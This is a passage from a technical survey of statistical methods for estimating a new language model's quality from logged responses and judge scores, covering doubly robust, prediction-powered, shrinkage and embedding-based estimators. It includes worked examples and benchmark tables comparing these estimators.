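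On long text, the noise term can overwhelm the estimate. For 500-token responses from policies 0.01 nats per token apart, the average squared weight is about 22,000. With 5,000 logs and the same raters, the noise alone gives a standard error of 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the reward model were perfect, the direct method would be almost exactly right, and the correction would make the estimate useless. Landesberg and Narayan found no gain from doubly robust estimators in their benchmark.

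### When the correction vanishes

Xiang and colleagues prove a general version of what happens in the logs without C. Their argument has two steps:

1. If no residual is larger than some limit R, the correction can't exceed R times the average weight in the log. If the average weight is below a small number a, the doubly robust estimate therefore lies within R × a of the direct method's. When the direct method is wrong by b, the doubly robust estimate is wrong by at least b − R × a.
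2. Over many repetitions the average weight must itself average 1. If it is below a in all but a fraction d of logs, it must average at least (1 − a)/d in the rest. With a and d both at 0.05, this is 19, so when the residuals are all similar, the correction is about 19 times too large in those logs.

So in most logs the estimate keeps nearly all of the reward model's bias, and in a few it has a very large error in the opposite direction. These errors cancel only when averaged over far more logs than any evaluator will collect.

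Suppose the weights follow the log-normal model, responses have 500 tokens, and the policies differ by 0.03 nats per token, or 15 nats in total. The average weight in a typical log of 5,000 responses is then only about 0.05. If the reward model is 0.20 too low on every response, the typical correction is 0.01. Half of the total weight belongs to responses that together make up about one in 46 million logged responses.

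Xiang and colleagues tested the estimator in a simulation where each response was a list of five numbers and the weights were exact. They increased the shift between the target policy and the logging policy in steps from 1 to 5. The reward model ignored the response, so the direct method's estimate stayed near zero while the true value rose from about 4 to 11.5. With 1,000 labelled responses, the doubly robust estimator's mean absolute error was 1.0 at a shift of 1. At a shift of 2 it was 6.4, with a standard deviation of 16.3 across 200 runs. At a shift of 5 it was 11.5, the same as the direct method's, with a standard deviation of 0.02.

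That last figure shows why agreement between repeated estimates is not reassuring. The estimates agreed because the correction had disappeared from all of them. The theoretical lower bound on the error held throughout but was less useful than the simulation. At shifts of 1 and 2 the bound was negative, so it ruled nothing out. At a shift of 3 it was 5.0, and the smallest error in the runs it covered was 6.1. Xiang and colleagues' own estimator avoids probability ratios by weighting logged responses according to their similarity in meaning to the new ones.

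### Prediction-powered inference: every weight set to one

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is a popular way to combine a few human labels with many predictions from a model. Its basic estimate of an average is

V_PPI = (1/N) × Σ r̂(x_j, y_j′) + (1/n) × Σ [r_i − r̂(x_i, y_i)],

which is the doubly robust formula with every weight equal to 1. When the labels are on a random sample of the target policy's own responses, 1 is the correct weight, and PPI is unbiased for any fixed reward model. Adding the mean residual to the direct method's estimate, the correction discussed in the previous section, is PPI with labels of this kind.

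With labels on the old model's responses, the estimate averages E_π[r̂] + E_0[r − r̂]. The true value is E_π[r̂] + E_π[r − r̂], so

bias = E_0[r − r̂] − E_π[r − r̂].

PPI's bias is the mean residual on the old model's responses minus the mean residual on the new model's, so a reward model that scores both 0.1 too low on average causes no bias. In the three-response example, the mean residual is 0.02 on the old model's responses and 0.20 on the new model's. PPI therefore estimates 0.53 and keeps nine-tenths of the direct method's bias, however many responses are logged.

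Calibrating the reward model on the same logs makes the PPI correction redundant. The isotonic map in the example gave A a score of 0.4 and both B and C a score of 0.65. This leaves residuals of −0.05 for B and 0.25 for C, which average 0.25 × (−0.05) + 0.05 × 0.25 = 0 on the logs, so PPI leaves the calibrated estimate at 0.60. With the correct weights, the same residuals average 0.30 × (−0.05) + 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.11, which raises the estimate to 0.71. Calibration still helps the doubly robust estimator because smaller residuals reduce its standard error with 100 logs from 0.09 to 0.055.

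A variant called PPI++ multiplies the reward model's contribution by a number λ:

V = (1/n) × Σ r_i + λ × [average of r̂ on fresh responses − average of r̂ on logs].

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 gives the average of the labels. The method picks λ to reduce variance, so an uninformative judge gets a λ near zero. This is a sensible safeguard when all the responses come from one model. But if the labels come from an older model, a λ near zero moves the estimate towards the older model's value.

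Guerdan and colleagues add that PPI assumes labels are missing at random. If crowdworkers decline to rate disturbing content, for instance, the ratings over-represent harmless responses. Their doubly robust estimator divides each weight by the probability that a rater completes the rating, so if half of the raters skip a kind of response, each rating from the rest counts double. In synthetic and partly synthetic tests, its confidence intervals remained valid under stronger sampling bias than those of PPI-type methods. The estimator still assumes that a given rater would judge a given response the same way in both settings.

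PPI can still be more accurate than the doubly robust estimator when overlap is poor, because its correction has little variance. In Xiang and colleagues' simulation, PPI's mean error was twice that of the doubly robust estimator at a shift of 1 (2.0 against 1.0), but smaller at a shift of 2 (4.0 against 6.4) and at every larger shift. PPI removed the part of the reward model's error that both policies shared, while the doubly robust correction removed almost none of the error.

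### Switching and shrinking large weights

Shrinking the largest weights reduces variance but removes some of the correction. Su, Dimakopoulou and colleagues (2019), in *Doubly robust off-policy evaluation with shrinkage*, show that replacing w with a smaller weight ŵ causes a bias of E_0[(ŵ − w)(r − r̂)], another instance of the product formula. Clipping removes only part of the residual from a doubly robust estimator, whereas it removes part of the reward itself from importance sampling. If every weight shrinks to zero, the doubly robust estimator becomes the direct method.

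Wang and colleagues propose a switching estimator, which applies the doubly robust correction to responses with weights below a threshold and uses the reward model alone for the rest. In the example, any threshold below 10 excludes C from the correction, and the estimator returns the biased value of 0.51. The logging policy rarely produced the responses with the largest weights, so switching relies on the reward model alone where it had the fewest labels to learn from. Large weights are common on long text. At a divergence of 5 nats, more than half of the target policy's responses have weights above 100.

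Su and colleagues derive a smooth alternative, ŵ = λw / (w² + λ), from a bound on the mean squared error. The weight hardly changes when w² is much smaller than λ, reaches its maximum of √λ/2 at w = √λ, and falls towards zero as w grows further. With λ = 100, C's weight drops from 10 to 5, which halves both the correction and its standard error. Clipping the weights at 5 has the same effect in this example.

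The table compares root mean squared errors in the example, assuming that raters make no errors and that there are enough fresh responses to make sampling noise negligible.

| Estimator | 20 logs | 100 logs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct method | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Importance sampling | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| Self-normalised importance sampling | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Doubly robust | 0.19 | 0.09 |
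| Doubly robust, λ = 100 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Self-normalised doubly robust | 0.13 | 0.05 |

Shrinkage improves accuracy with 20 logs but reduces it with 100. The estimator in the last row divides the sum of weighted residuals by the sum of the weights instead of by n. It is about as accurate as self-normalised importance sampling, which uses no reward model. Dividing by the total weight already removes the noise from the general level of the rewards, so a reward model helps only if the residuals vary less than the rewards, but this one is wrong about the response that matters most. With the calibrated scores, the self-normalised doubly robust error at 100 logs falls to about 0.035.

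An evaluator has to choose λ or the threshold without knowing the true value. Both papers choose it by minimising an estimate of the variance plus an upper bound on the squared bias. Wang and colleagues' bound assumes that the reward model is as wrong as possible on every response above the threshold, which is safe but favours large weights. Su and colleagues recommend taking the smallest of three bias estimates, one of which is computed directly from the logged residuals. In a log without C that estimate is zero for any λ, so the procedure can't detect the error it is meant to control.

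The published tests of these methods are favourable but come from much easier problems. They turn classification datasets into decision problems in which the policy picks a class and earns a reward if the class is correct. In Dudík and colleagues' version, the logging policy chose uniformly among at most 26 classes, so no importance weight could exceed 26. In those tests, the doubly robust estimator had a lower error than importance weighting, and the direct method had a much larger bias. Wang and colleagues found that switching improved on the doubly robust estimator over ten such datasets, especially with noisy rewards.

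Su and colleagues tested their shrinkage estimator in 108 conditions, and it was usually more accurate than the alternatives. With a fitted reward model and the best λ for each method, simple clipping beat the smooth formula about twice as often as it lost. The smooth formula won more often when there was no reward model, although Su and colleagues expected the error bound behind it to be tighter with a more accurate reward model.

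### Estimating how often the new model would be preferred

*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye et al., 2025) adapts the estimator to pairwise preferences. Each record contains a prompt, two responses y1 and y2 that a reference policy generated independently, and a label Z that is 1 if a person preferred y1 and 0 otherwise. The goal is to estimate the probability that a person prefers a response from the target policy to one from the reference policy. Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, this probability has a fixed zero point.

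A preference model g(y, y′) predicts the probability that people prefer y to y′. The estimate averages the following expression over the records:

½ × [ḡ(y1) + ḡ(y2)] + ½ × [w(y1) − w(y2)] × [Z − g(y1, y2)],

where ḡ(y) is the model's average prediction for fresh target responses against y. The first term is the direct method, and the second is the correction. Suppose y1 is more typical of the target policy than y2, so it has the larger weight. If y1 wins more often than the model predicted, the estimate rises. If the weights are equal, the record adds no correction.

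The estimate is consistent (it approaches the true value as the data grow) if either the preference model or the reference policy's probabilities are right. As before, the bias depends on the product of the two errors. Xu and colleagues also prove that the estimator achieves the smallest possible mean squared error in large samples if both errors shrink and their product shrinks faster than 1/√n. It is enough for each error to shrink slightly faster than n^(−1/4). The proofs assume an upper limit on the importance weights, though these weights can be extremely large for long text.

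Preferences carry less information per label than ratings do. If the rewards in the three-response example are Bradley–Terry scores, the target policy beats the logging policy with probability 0.558. The reward model that underrates C predicts 0.514, so the correction has to add 0.044. Because each label is a single win or loss, the correction's standard error is about 0.07 with 100 labelled pairs. Reducing it to 0.044, the size of the bias, would take about 280 pairs.

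Xu and colleagues tested the estimator on film reviews. They fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters as the reference policy, trained a second policy to write more positive reviews, and labelled pairs with a sentiment classifier. The trained policy's true probability of winning was 0.681. They then tested the estimator with the preference model replaced by random numbers, the reference policy replaced by the model before fine-tuning, or both.

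Over 500 simulations, the error was far larger when both parts were wrong than in the other cases, and it barely improved beyond 800 pairs. When at least one part was right, the error fell substantially as the data grew, and when both were right it was close to zero at 1,500 pairs. These results agree with the theory, but they come from one task and one pair of small, related models, and a correct preference model was possible because a classifier produced the labels. With human judgements, neither part is likely to be exactly right, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the variance can be high when the two policies differ substantially.

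They also use the estimate as a training objective. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, one version of their method won 57 percent of dialogue comparisons against a standard reinforcement learning method that used the same reward model. They clip the importance weights to keep training stable, so correct probabilities alone no longer guarantee an unbiased estimate.

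## Weights based on meaning or score instead of exact wording

Importance sampling and the doubly robust correction both weight a logged response by the probability of its exact wording. If one model answers "Canberra" and another "It's Canberra", raters will treat the answers alike, but the importance weight for either string can be tiny or enormous. Two models can therefore say much the same things with very little overlap in wording. Several methods use the overlap in what the models say by comparing how often they produce a kind of response, instead of a particular string.

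### Marginalised weights

Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*, developed the idea for problems with thousands of possible actions, such as recommending films. They attach an embedding e to each action. This is a description, such as a film's genre or a list of numbers from a neural network. The marginalised weight is

w(x, e) = p(e | x, π) / p(e | x, π0),

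where p(e | x, π) is the total probability that the policy π gives a response with description e. This weight replaces the ordinary one in the importance sampling formula.

If the logs have full support, the marginalised weight is the average of the ordinary weights over logged responses that share a description. Suppose the old model uses two phrasings of an answer equally often, and the new model uses the first 95 percent of the time. The ordinary weights are 1.9 and 0.1, but the marginalised weight is 1 for both. Averaging removes this variation, so the variance is never higher than with ordinary weights, as Saito and Joachims prove.

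The estimate is unbiased under two conditions. First, the logging policy must have some chance of producing each description that the target policy can produce. This is easier to satisfy than the same requirement for responses. In one of their examples, the logging policy never takes an action that the target policy takes a fifth of the time, but all three possible descriptions still occur in the logs, and no weight exceeds 1.5. Second, the description must capture everything about a response that affects its reward, so that responses to the same prompt have the same expected reward if they share a description.

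Suppose A, B and C in the three-response example are meanings, each with many phrasings. A description that separates all three gives the earlier weights of 0.29, 1.2 and 10, regardless of text length. A description that groups B and C together gives both a weight of 0.80 / 0.30 = 2.67. The table shows the results for 100 logs and raters who make no errors.

| What the description separates | Expected estimate (true value 0.71) | Effective sample size | Root mean squared error |
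|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.71 | 18% | 0.19 |
| A from the other two | 0.60 | 46% | 0.13 |
| Nothing | 0.475 | 100% | 0.235 |

Merging B and C reduces the error with 100 logs but increases it from 0.06 to 0.11 with 1,000. Saito and Joachims recommend deliberately dropping parts of an embedding when the reduction in variance outweighs the added bias.

Their formula for the bias adds up a term for each pair of responses that share a description. For B and C, the term is

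0.30 × (0.25 / 0.30) × (0.05 / 0.30) × (0.6 − 0.9) × (10 − 1.2) = −0.11.

The first three factors measure how often the shared description leaves doubt about which response the old model gave. The last two are the differences in reward and in ordinary weight. The difference in weights grows as the policies diverge, so a poor description does the most harm when the two models are very different.

A text embedding can easily miss whether an answer is correct. For example, it might place right and wrong solutions to a mathematics problem together because they differ by one digit. If the old model is right half the time and the new one 80 percent of the time, every weight is then 1, and the new model's estimated accuracy is 50 percent instead of 80 percent.

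An embedding can also be too detailed. A list of 1,024 continuous numbers is different for practically every text, so weights based on it are effectively the ordinary weights. For text, the evaluator therefore needs a rule for treating nearby embeddings as similar.

### Neighbourhoods of similar sentences

Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data*, use a kernel, a function that gives a pair of sentences a value that falls as the distance between them grows. In their setting, a policy picks a prompt for each user, a fixed language model turns the prompt into a sentence, and the user clicks or doesn't. Since different prompts can lead to similar sentences, they compute the weights from the sentences:

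w(x, s) = π(φ(s) | x) / π0(φ(s) | x).

Here φ(s) is the neighbourhood of the sentence s, and π(φ(s) | x) is the average kernel value between s and sentences drawn from π. If the kernel counts all sentences within a fixed distance of s equally and ignores the rest, the weight is a ratio of two counts. For example, if 12 of 200 samples from the target policy fall within that distance of a logged sentence, compared with 3 of 200 from the logging policy, the sentence's weight is 4. The logging policy therefore only has to produce sentences similar to the target policy's, not identical ones.

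This calculation needs samples but no token probabilities, so an evaluator could apply it to a commercial model, as long as the old model can still be sampled. Kernel width controls the same trade-off as the detail of an embedding. A very wide kernel counts every sentence as a neighbour, which makes all the weights 1.

Kiyohara and colleagues use the weights to learn a better policy from logs. They estimate the denominator once, before training, because it doesn't depend on the policy they are improving. In an experiment with personalised film descriptions, they report a fivefold gain in performance. This gain measures the quality of the learned policies, so it is only indirect evidence of how well the weights estimate a policy's value. The logging and learned policies also used the same language model to write the sentences, and the outputs of two separately trained models could overlap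 much less.

### OTROPE: matching new responses to labelled old ones

Xiang and colleagues base their estimator, OTROPE, on optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the lowest total cost. The method needs n labelled logged responses and N unlabelled fresh ones, and has five steps:

1. Score all the responses with the reward model.
2. Convert each prompt and response, taken together, into an embedding.
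3. Compute the distance c_ij between logged item i and fresh item j.
4. Choose amounts Γ_ij ≥ 0 that minimise the total cost Σ Γ_ij c_ij, with each fresh item receiving a total of 1/N. The weight w_i of a logged item is the total it sends out, Σ_j Γ_ij.
5. Add the weighted residuals to the direct method's estimate:

V = (1/N) × Σ r̂(x_j, y_j′) + Σ w_i × [r_i − r̂(x_i, y_i)].

Step 4 has a simple exact solution because nothing limits how much a logged item may send. Each fresh item receives its whole share from the nearest logged item, so w_i is the fraction of fresh items whose nearest logged item is i. OTROPE therefore assumes that the reward model makes the same error on a new response as on the most similar logged one, which may answer a different prompt. In practice, Xiang and colleagues smooth the solution so that a fresh item can draw on several neighbours, which also speeds up the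 computation.

The weights always add up to 1, so the correction can't vanish as the doubly robust correction does on long text. In the three-response example, suppose the embedding separates A, B and C cleanly and there are many fresh responses. Half of the fresh responses are C, so the logged Cs share half of the total weight, whether there is one or nine. The estimate is then exactly 0.71 whenever the log contains a C. When it contains none, the fresh Cs are assigned the residual of A or B, which is zero, and the estimate is 0.51. The root mean squared error is 0.12 with 20 logged responses and 0.015 with 100, compared with 0.19 and 0.09 for the doubly robust estimator. The error would be higher with noisy raters, because a log with a single C puts half of the total weight on one rating.

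### Why the number of dimensions matters

Xiang and colleagues prove that OTROPE approaches the true value under three assumptions:

- Overlap: the logs can contain embeddings arbitrarily close to any that the target policy produces.
- Smoothness: the residual depends only on the embedding and changes by at most L times the distance between two embeddings.
- Local mass: a ball of small radius η around any target embedding contains at least a share c × η^d0 of the logging policy's responses, for some constant c.

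The exponent d0 is the intrinsic dimension of the data. If d is the number of coordinates in the embedding, the error is of order

N^(−1/2) + n^(−1/d0) + N^(−1/d).

The middle term reflects the distance from a new response to its nearest labelled neighbour. A ball holds about one of n logged responses when η^d0 is about 1/n, so the typical distance is about n^(−1/d0). Xiang and colleagues estimate d0 at about 24 for one of their datasets and 29 for the other. With d0 = 24, ten times as many labels would shrink this term by only 9 percent, and halving it would take about 17 million times as many labels.

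A more direct argument removes the last term, which looks even worse. With exact matching, the weighted residual differs from the average residual of the sampled fresh responses by at most L times the average distance to the nearest neighbour. That average residual differs from its expected value by an amount of order N^(−1/2). The main limit on accuracy is therefore the number of labels. Errors can shrink much faster than n^(−1/d0) if the residual changes along only a few directions, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this, so the case for the method depends on experiments.

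A second theorem shows that if the reward model's largest error on any response shrinks to zero, the estimate approaches the true value for any non-negative weights that add up to 1. OTROPE is doubly robust in this sense, although prediction-powered inference, which uses equal weights, has the same guarantee.

### Tests on simulated data and human preferences

In the previous section's simulation, OTROPE's mean error was 0.24 at a shift of 1 and 1.0 at a shift of 2, about a quarter of the next-lowest error in each case. At a shift of 5, its error was 6.2, more than half of the true value of 11.5. The test also favored OTROPE, because the embedding had only two coordinates and one was the exact combination of response features that determined the reward. When Xiang and colleagues changed the spread of the responses but not their average, prediction-powered inference was slightly more accurate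 than OTROPE.

They tested on real text with two collections of preference data, RewardBench 2 and Chatbot Arena. A response was labelled 1 if people preferred it to a response from a pool of opponents, so a model's value was its win rate. In Chatbot Arena, the labelled responses came from Koala 13B, and the targets were GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, with true win rates of 0.755 and 0.607. In RewardBench 2, the logs came from three Llama and Qwen models, and the targets were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a mixture of its responses with human-written ones.

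Five small language models acted as judges. A small network, trained on the labelled logs, used each embedding to set how much each judge counted. Xiang and colleagues compressed the embeddings from 2,048 coordinates to 128. Token probabilities were unavailable, so they trained a classifier to distinguish old responses from new ones and used it to obtain the weights for importance sampling and the doubly robust estimator. The table gives mean absolute errors over ten runs, with standard deviations for OTROPE in brackets.

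| Estimator | Claude and human | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 0.263 | 0.273 | 0.414 | 0.272 |
| Doubly robust | 0.129 | 0.125 | 0.088 | 0.065 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.105 | 0.139 | 0.086 | 0.075 |
| OTROPE | 0.071 (0.046) | 0.103 (0.077) | 0.049 (0.018) | 0.010 (0.007) |

OTROPE had the lowest error in every column. It also had the lowest error when a majority vote replaced the trained combination of judges. Its advantage is clear on Chatbot Arena. For Claude alone, the gap between OTROPE and the doubly robust estimator is smaller than one standard error of OTROPE's average over ten runs.

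To evaluate GPT-4, OTROPE used 1,600 labels on Koala's responses, but about 50 labels on GPT-4's own responses would have given the same average error. The Koala labels were almost as good as new ones for evaluating GPT-3.5-Turbo, where the equivalent number is about 1,500, but nearly worthless for Claude, where it is only 8.

Xiang and colleagues attribute the large spread on RewardBench 2 to using pools of models. The weights also seem unstable. Each run for Claude used 1,400 of the same 1,408 logged comparisons, so the data hardly changed between runs. Under majority voting the judges' verdicts didn't change either, but the standard deviation of OTROPE's error was 0.083, while no other estimator's exceeded 0.008.

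Poor overlap probably contributed. The distance from a target response to its nearest logged response was similar in both datasets, at about 0.95 on RewardBench 2 and 0.86 on Chatbot Arena. On RewardBench 2, this was nearly six times the distance to the nearest other target response, while on Chatbot Arena the two distances were about equal. The ratio was high on RewardBench 2 mainly because the target responses there lay very close to one another. A ratio near 1 therefore doesn't mean that the logs contain close matches.

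Much of the improvement comes from adding the residuals, even with equal weights. For the mixture of Claude and human responses, the judges alone had an error of 0.256. Adding the logged residuals with equal weights, as prediction-powered inference does, reduced it to 0.105, and the transport weights reduced it further to 0.071. Applying the transport weights directly to the labels, without the judges, gave an error of 0.258. Xiang and colleagues emphasise that OTROPE with small judges had a lower error than DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger judge, whose error for GPT-4 was 0.153. But the DeepSeek-V3.1 estimate was not corrected with human labels, and prediction-powered inference with the small judges also had a lower error.

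The results also depend on the embedding. With TF-IDF, a simple method based on word counts, the doubly robust estimator tied with OTROPE for GPT-3.5-Turbo, with an error of 0.006. Under majority voting it beat OTROPE for GPT-4, with an error of 0.105 against 0.114. Keeping 64 coordinates instead of 128 raised OTROPE's majority-vote error for GPT-3.5-Turbo from 0.013 to 0.106, close to the 0.108 of prediction-powered inference. Some of the discarded detail must have mattered for the residuals, even though an intrinsic dimension of 24 would suggest that 64 coordinates are plenty. Without labels on the new model's responses, an evaluator would have had no direct way to see that 128 was the better setting.

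### Weights that depend only on the judge's score

A judge's score is also a description of a response, with a single coordinate. If the label depends on the response only through its score, the correct marginalised weight is the density of that score among the target policy's responses divided by its density in the logs. Landesberg and Narayan approximate this ratio by smoothing the token-based weights:

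1. Rescale the raw weights so that they average 1.
2. Fit two isotonic regressions of weight on score, one that never falls and one that never rises. A constant weight of 1 can be a third candidate.
3. Mix the candidates in the proportions that minimise the variance of weight × calibrated score.
4. If the variance of the mixed weights is above 1, shrink them towards 1 until it isn't.

The third step can remove the whole correction. In the three-response example, the reward model scores C between A and B. The rising fit gives B and C a shared weight of 2.67, and the falling fit gives every response a weight of 1. The variance of weight × calibrated score is 0.55 for the rising fit and 0.013 for the falling fit, and the best mixture uses only the falling fit. The estimate is therefore 0.475, the old model's value, with an effective sample size of 100 percent.

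This can happen whenever the new model is better than the old one. The correct weights then tend to rise with the score, which increases the variance of the product of weight and score. Minimising that variance favours flatter weights and so discards evidence of the improvement.

The fourth step also makes the effective sample size uninformative, because weights with an average of 1 and a variance of at most 1 have an effective sample size of at least 50 percent, however poor the overlap is. In Landesberg and Narayan's benchmark, smoothing raised the effective sample size from below 1 percent to 95 percent for the model with a different system prompt, 82 percent for the larger model and 85 percent for the deliberately unhelpful one.

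These figures limit how far an estimate can move from the average of the logs. The difference between the two is the covariance of the weights and the calibrated scores, which can't exceed the product of their standard deviations. An effective sample size of 95 percent implies that the weights have a standard deviation of about 0.22. If the calibrated scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, the estimate must lie within about 0.03 of the old model's average, whatever the new model's true value is. The limit for the unhelpful model is about 0.06, but its value was about 0.48, compared with roughly 0.75 for the others.

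Smoothing the weights reduced the root mean squared error from 0.160 to 0.025, but that figure leaves out the unhelpful model. The remaining models had values close to the old model's, so an estimator that returned the average of the logs would also have had a small error, but it could not have ranked them. This fits the chance-level rankings mentioned earlier.

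## Tests that compare the estimators on language models

Landesberg and Narayan ran direct, importance-weighted and doubly robust estimators side by side on the same chat responses. Five policies each answered 4,961 English prompts that opened conversations on Chatbot Arena. The logging policy was Llama 3.3 70B, told only to be a helpful assistant, and the other four were:

- an identical copy with a different random seed
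- the larger Llama 3.1 405B with the same system prompt
- the 70B model told to imagine parallel universes and choose the response that would most improve the user's life
- the 70B model told to confuse and mislead the user

GPT-4.1 nano, the cheap judge, scored every response from 0 to 100. GPT-5 also scored them with the same instructions, and its scores served as ground truth. The benchmark covers 13 estimators, samples of 500 to about 5,000 prompts, and labels for 5 to 100 percent of the logged responses, with 50 random draws of each combination.

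### Fresh responses mattered most for ranking

The table shows results for seven of the estimators, averaged over all sample sizes and label budgets. "Pairs in order" is the share of policy pairs that an estimator ranked correctly. Random guessing would rank 50 percent of the pairs correctly and pick the best policy 20 percent of the time. The last column leaves out the unhelpful policy.

| Estimator | Pairs in order | Picked the best policy | Root mean squared error |
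|---|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores on fresh responses | 90.9% | 79.6% | 0.083 |
| Direct method, calibrated on score | 91.8% | 84.1% | 0.022 |
| Direct method, calibrated on score and length | 94.4% | 89.5% | 0.026 |
| Doubly robust, raw weights | 78.3% | 46.3% | 0.046 |
| Doubly robust, stabilised weights, score and length | 94.1% | 87.7% | 0.026 |
| Self-normalised importance sampling | 38.3% | 8.7% | 0.160 |
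| Importance sampling, stabilised weights | 47.1% | 19.0% | 0.025 |

Raw judge scores ranked 91 percent of pairs correctly, so most of the ranking accuracy came from having the new models' own responses to score. Calibrating on the score alone mainly corrected the level of the estimates. Adding length to the calibration improved the ranking but slightly increased the error in the values, so the better calibration depends on whether a developer wants to choose a model or report its quality.

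The ranking task was also easier than it looks from the 94 percent score, because four of the ten pairs formed by the five policies include the unhelpful policy. An estimator that recognised only that policy and guessed the order of the other six pairs would average 70 percent. If the best direct method always ranked the unhelpful policy last, it ordered about 91 percent of the other six pairs correctly. One of those six compares the logging policy with its copy, which have the same true value. The "correct" order of that pair is meaningless, because GPT-5's average was higher for one of them only by chance.

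With about 5,000 prompts and 250 labels, the direct method ordered 99 percent of pairs of policies correctly. At that size, all 50 draws use nearly the same responses and judge scores, and differ mainly in which responses are labelled. The 99 percent therefore measures how stable one comparison of five policies is, and is weak evidence of how often the method would succeed with other models.

Landesberg and Narayan expected the doubly robust estimator to do best and were surprised that it only matched the direct method. But their correction uses the difference between two fits of the calibration map, rather than the difference between GPT-5's labels and the predictions. One fit uses all the labelled responses, and the other leaves out a group that includes the response in question. The two fits are nearly the same, so their difference contains little information about the judge's errors.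 Large raw weights magnify it into noise, while stabilised weights leave it close to zero. The design therefore made a near tie almost inevitable. A doubly robust estimator that subtracted predictions from GPT-5's labels could have done better or worse.

### Why the stabilised weights could not rank the models

| Target policy | Effective sample size, raw weights | Effective sample size, stabilised weights | Tail index of raw weights |
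|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copy | 26.2% | 99.0% | 1.08 |
| Parallel-universes prompt | 0.6% | 95.4% | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.7% | 82.1% | 0.32 |
| Unhelpful | 0.4% | 84.6% | 0.13 |

The raw weights for the 405B model spanned about 130 orders of magnitude. With an effective sample size of 0.4 percent, the self-normalised importance sampling estimate for the unhelpful policy was effectively based on about 20 responses from a helpful model. The draws reuse the same pool of logged responses and weights, so a chance pattern in a few heavily weighted responses can recur in most draws. The estimator's ranking accuracy of 38 percent therefore doesn't mean that such weights tend to reverse the true order.

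The tail index measures how quickly very large weights become rare. A value below 2 implies infinite variance, and a value below 1 implies an infinite average. Correct importance weights can't average more than 1, so the last three values in the table can't describe the true distribution. Either the log is far too small to show how the weights behave, or the recorded probabilities are wrong.

The sampling temperature may have caused errors in the weights. All five policies sampled at 0.7, and Landesberg and Narayan treat the recorded probabilities as exact because the software excluded no tokens. But if the scoring service calculated those probabilities at a temperature of 1, the weights for the three changed policies were wrong. The correct weights would probably have varied more, since a low temperature usually widens the gap between two models. A temperature mismatch can't explain the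 copy's 26 percent, because the same error would be in both probabilities and would cancel.

As the previous section explained, stabilising pulled every estimate towards the logging policy's average, which kept the errors small. The remaining differences between the estimates were mostly noise, so they ranked the policies no better than guessing. A benchmark should include the logging policy's average as a baseline to expose this kind of failure.

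### Intervals, and how much the judge could tell

Intervals based on raw judge scores never contained the true value. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) reanalysed a public sample from the benchmark, with 480 labelled responses from the logging policy. The judge's average was 0.840 and GPT-5's was 0.754, a gap large enough to explain the misses. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error of the judge's average would be about 0.004, so the interval would miss by roughly 20 standard errors.

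After calibration, intervals from the bootstrap described earlier contained the true value about 95 percent of the time. Intervals from a jackknife, which refits the calibration map several times with part of the labels left out, contained it only 70 to 89 percent of the time. These figures exclude the unhelpful policy, so they apply only where the map was roughly right.

Intervals from stabilised importance sampling contained the true value 99 percent of the time, but they were too wide to be useful. Their interval score, which is the width plus a penalty for misses, was 0.57, compared with about 0.05 for the direct method. Because misses were rare, nearly all of the 0.57 is width, so a typical interval covered about half of the scale from 0 to 1.

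The judge was a weak measure of individual responses. In Sood's sample, it gave 61 percent of them a score of exactly 0.85. Its scores had a correlation of 0.39 with GPT-5's, so they explained about 15 percent of the variation in GPT-5's scores. The best judge in Lyu and Thompson's comparison explained even less, 8.5 percent of the variation in workers' ratings.

Sood concludes that the judge is better at comparing responses than at scoring them, and recommends estimating how often one policy beats another. The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The judge ordered 64 percent of pairs of labelled responses correctly, with ties counted as half. Two normally distributed measures with a correlation of 0.39 would agree on 63 percent of pairs, so the comparisons contain about as much information as the scores. Estimating a win rate avoids the problem of the judge's scale, but calibration addresses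 that too.

A smaller test in the same reanalysis compares responses to the same prompt. The judge gave both responses the same score in 23 of 49 pairs. Its scores ranked 22 of the other 26 pairs correctly, including all 18 that involved the unhelpful policy. The remaining eight pairs compared the logging policy with its copy or with the parallel-universes prompt, and the judge ranked four of them correctly. A judge with scores this coarse needs thousands of prompts to distinguish similar models.

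### The unhelpful policy

The residual test rejected the calibration map for the unhelpful policy, whose value the map overestimated by 0.31, and accepted it for the other three. Landesberg and Narayan report a corrected value of about 0.48 for the unhelpful policy, but this is more likely the estimate before correction. If 0.48 were the corrected value, the original estimate would have been 0.79. That is above the other policies' roughly 0.75, so the direct method would have ranked the unhelpful policy first. The true value was therefore probably about 0.17.

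On 20 matched prompts in Sood's sample, the judge scored the unhelpful responses 0.54 lower than the logging policy's, and GPT-5 scored them 0.65 lower, so the judge detected most of the difference. The error more likely came from the calibration map. It was fitted to responses from a helpful model, 86 percent of which had judge scores of at least 0.85, so the fit had few examples of very low scores. Subtracting those gaps from the averages in the sample puts the unhelpful policy at about 0.30 by the judge's scores and 0.11 by GPT-5's. The raw judge scores would then have been about 0.19 too high, so calibration probably made this estimate worse.

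The test caught the error, but this was an easy case because a developer could have seen from the raw scores that something was wrong with the policy. The benchmark has no subtly overrated policy, such as one trained to maximize the judge's scores, so it doesn't show how the test performs in that more important case.

### Code with a judge that could not grade it

In the experiment on Python exercises mentioned earlier, GPT-4o-mini was the judge and overrated its own code by 0.065. The calibration labels came from GPT-4o, which passed the unit tests 87.4 percent of the time. The pass rate was 87.2 percent for GPT-4o with an expert prompt, 87.4 percent for GPT-4o with a minimal prompt, 80.9 percent for GPT-4o-mini, and 56.0 percent for a policy told to write faulty code.

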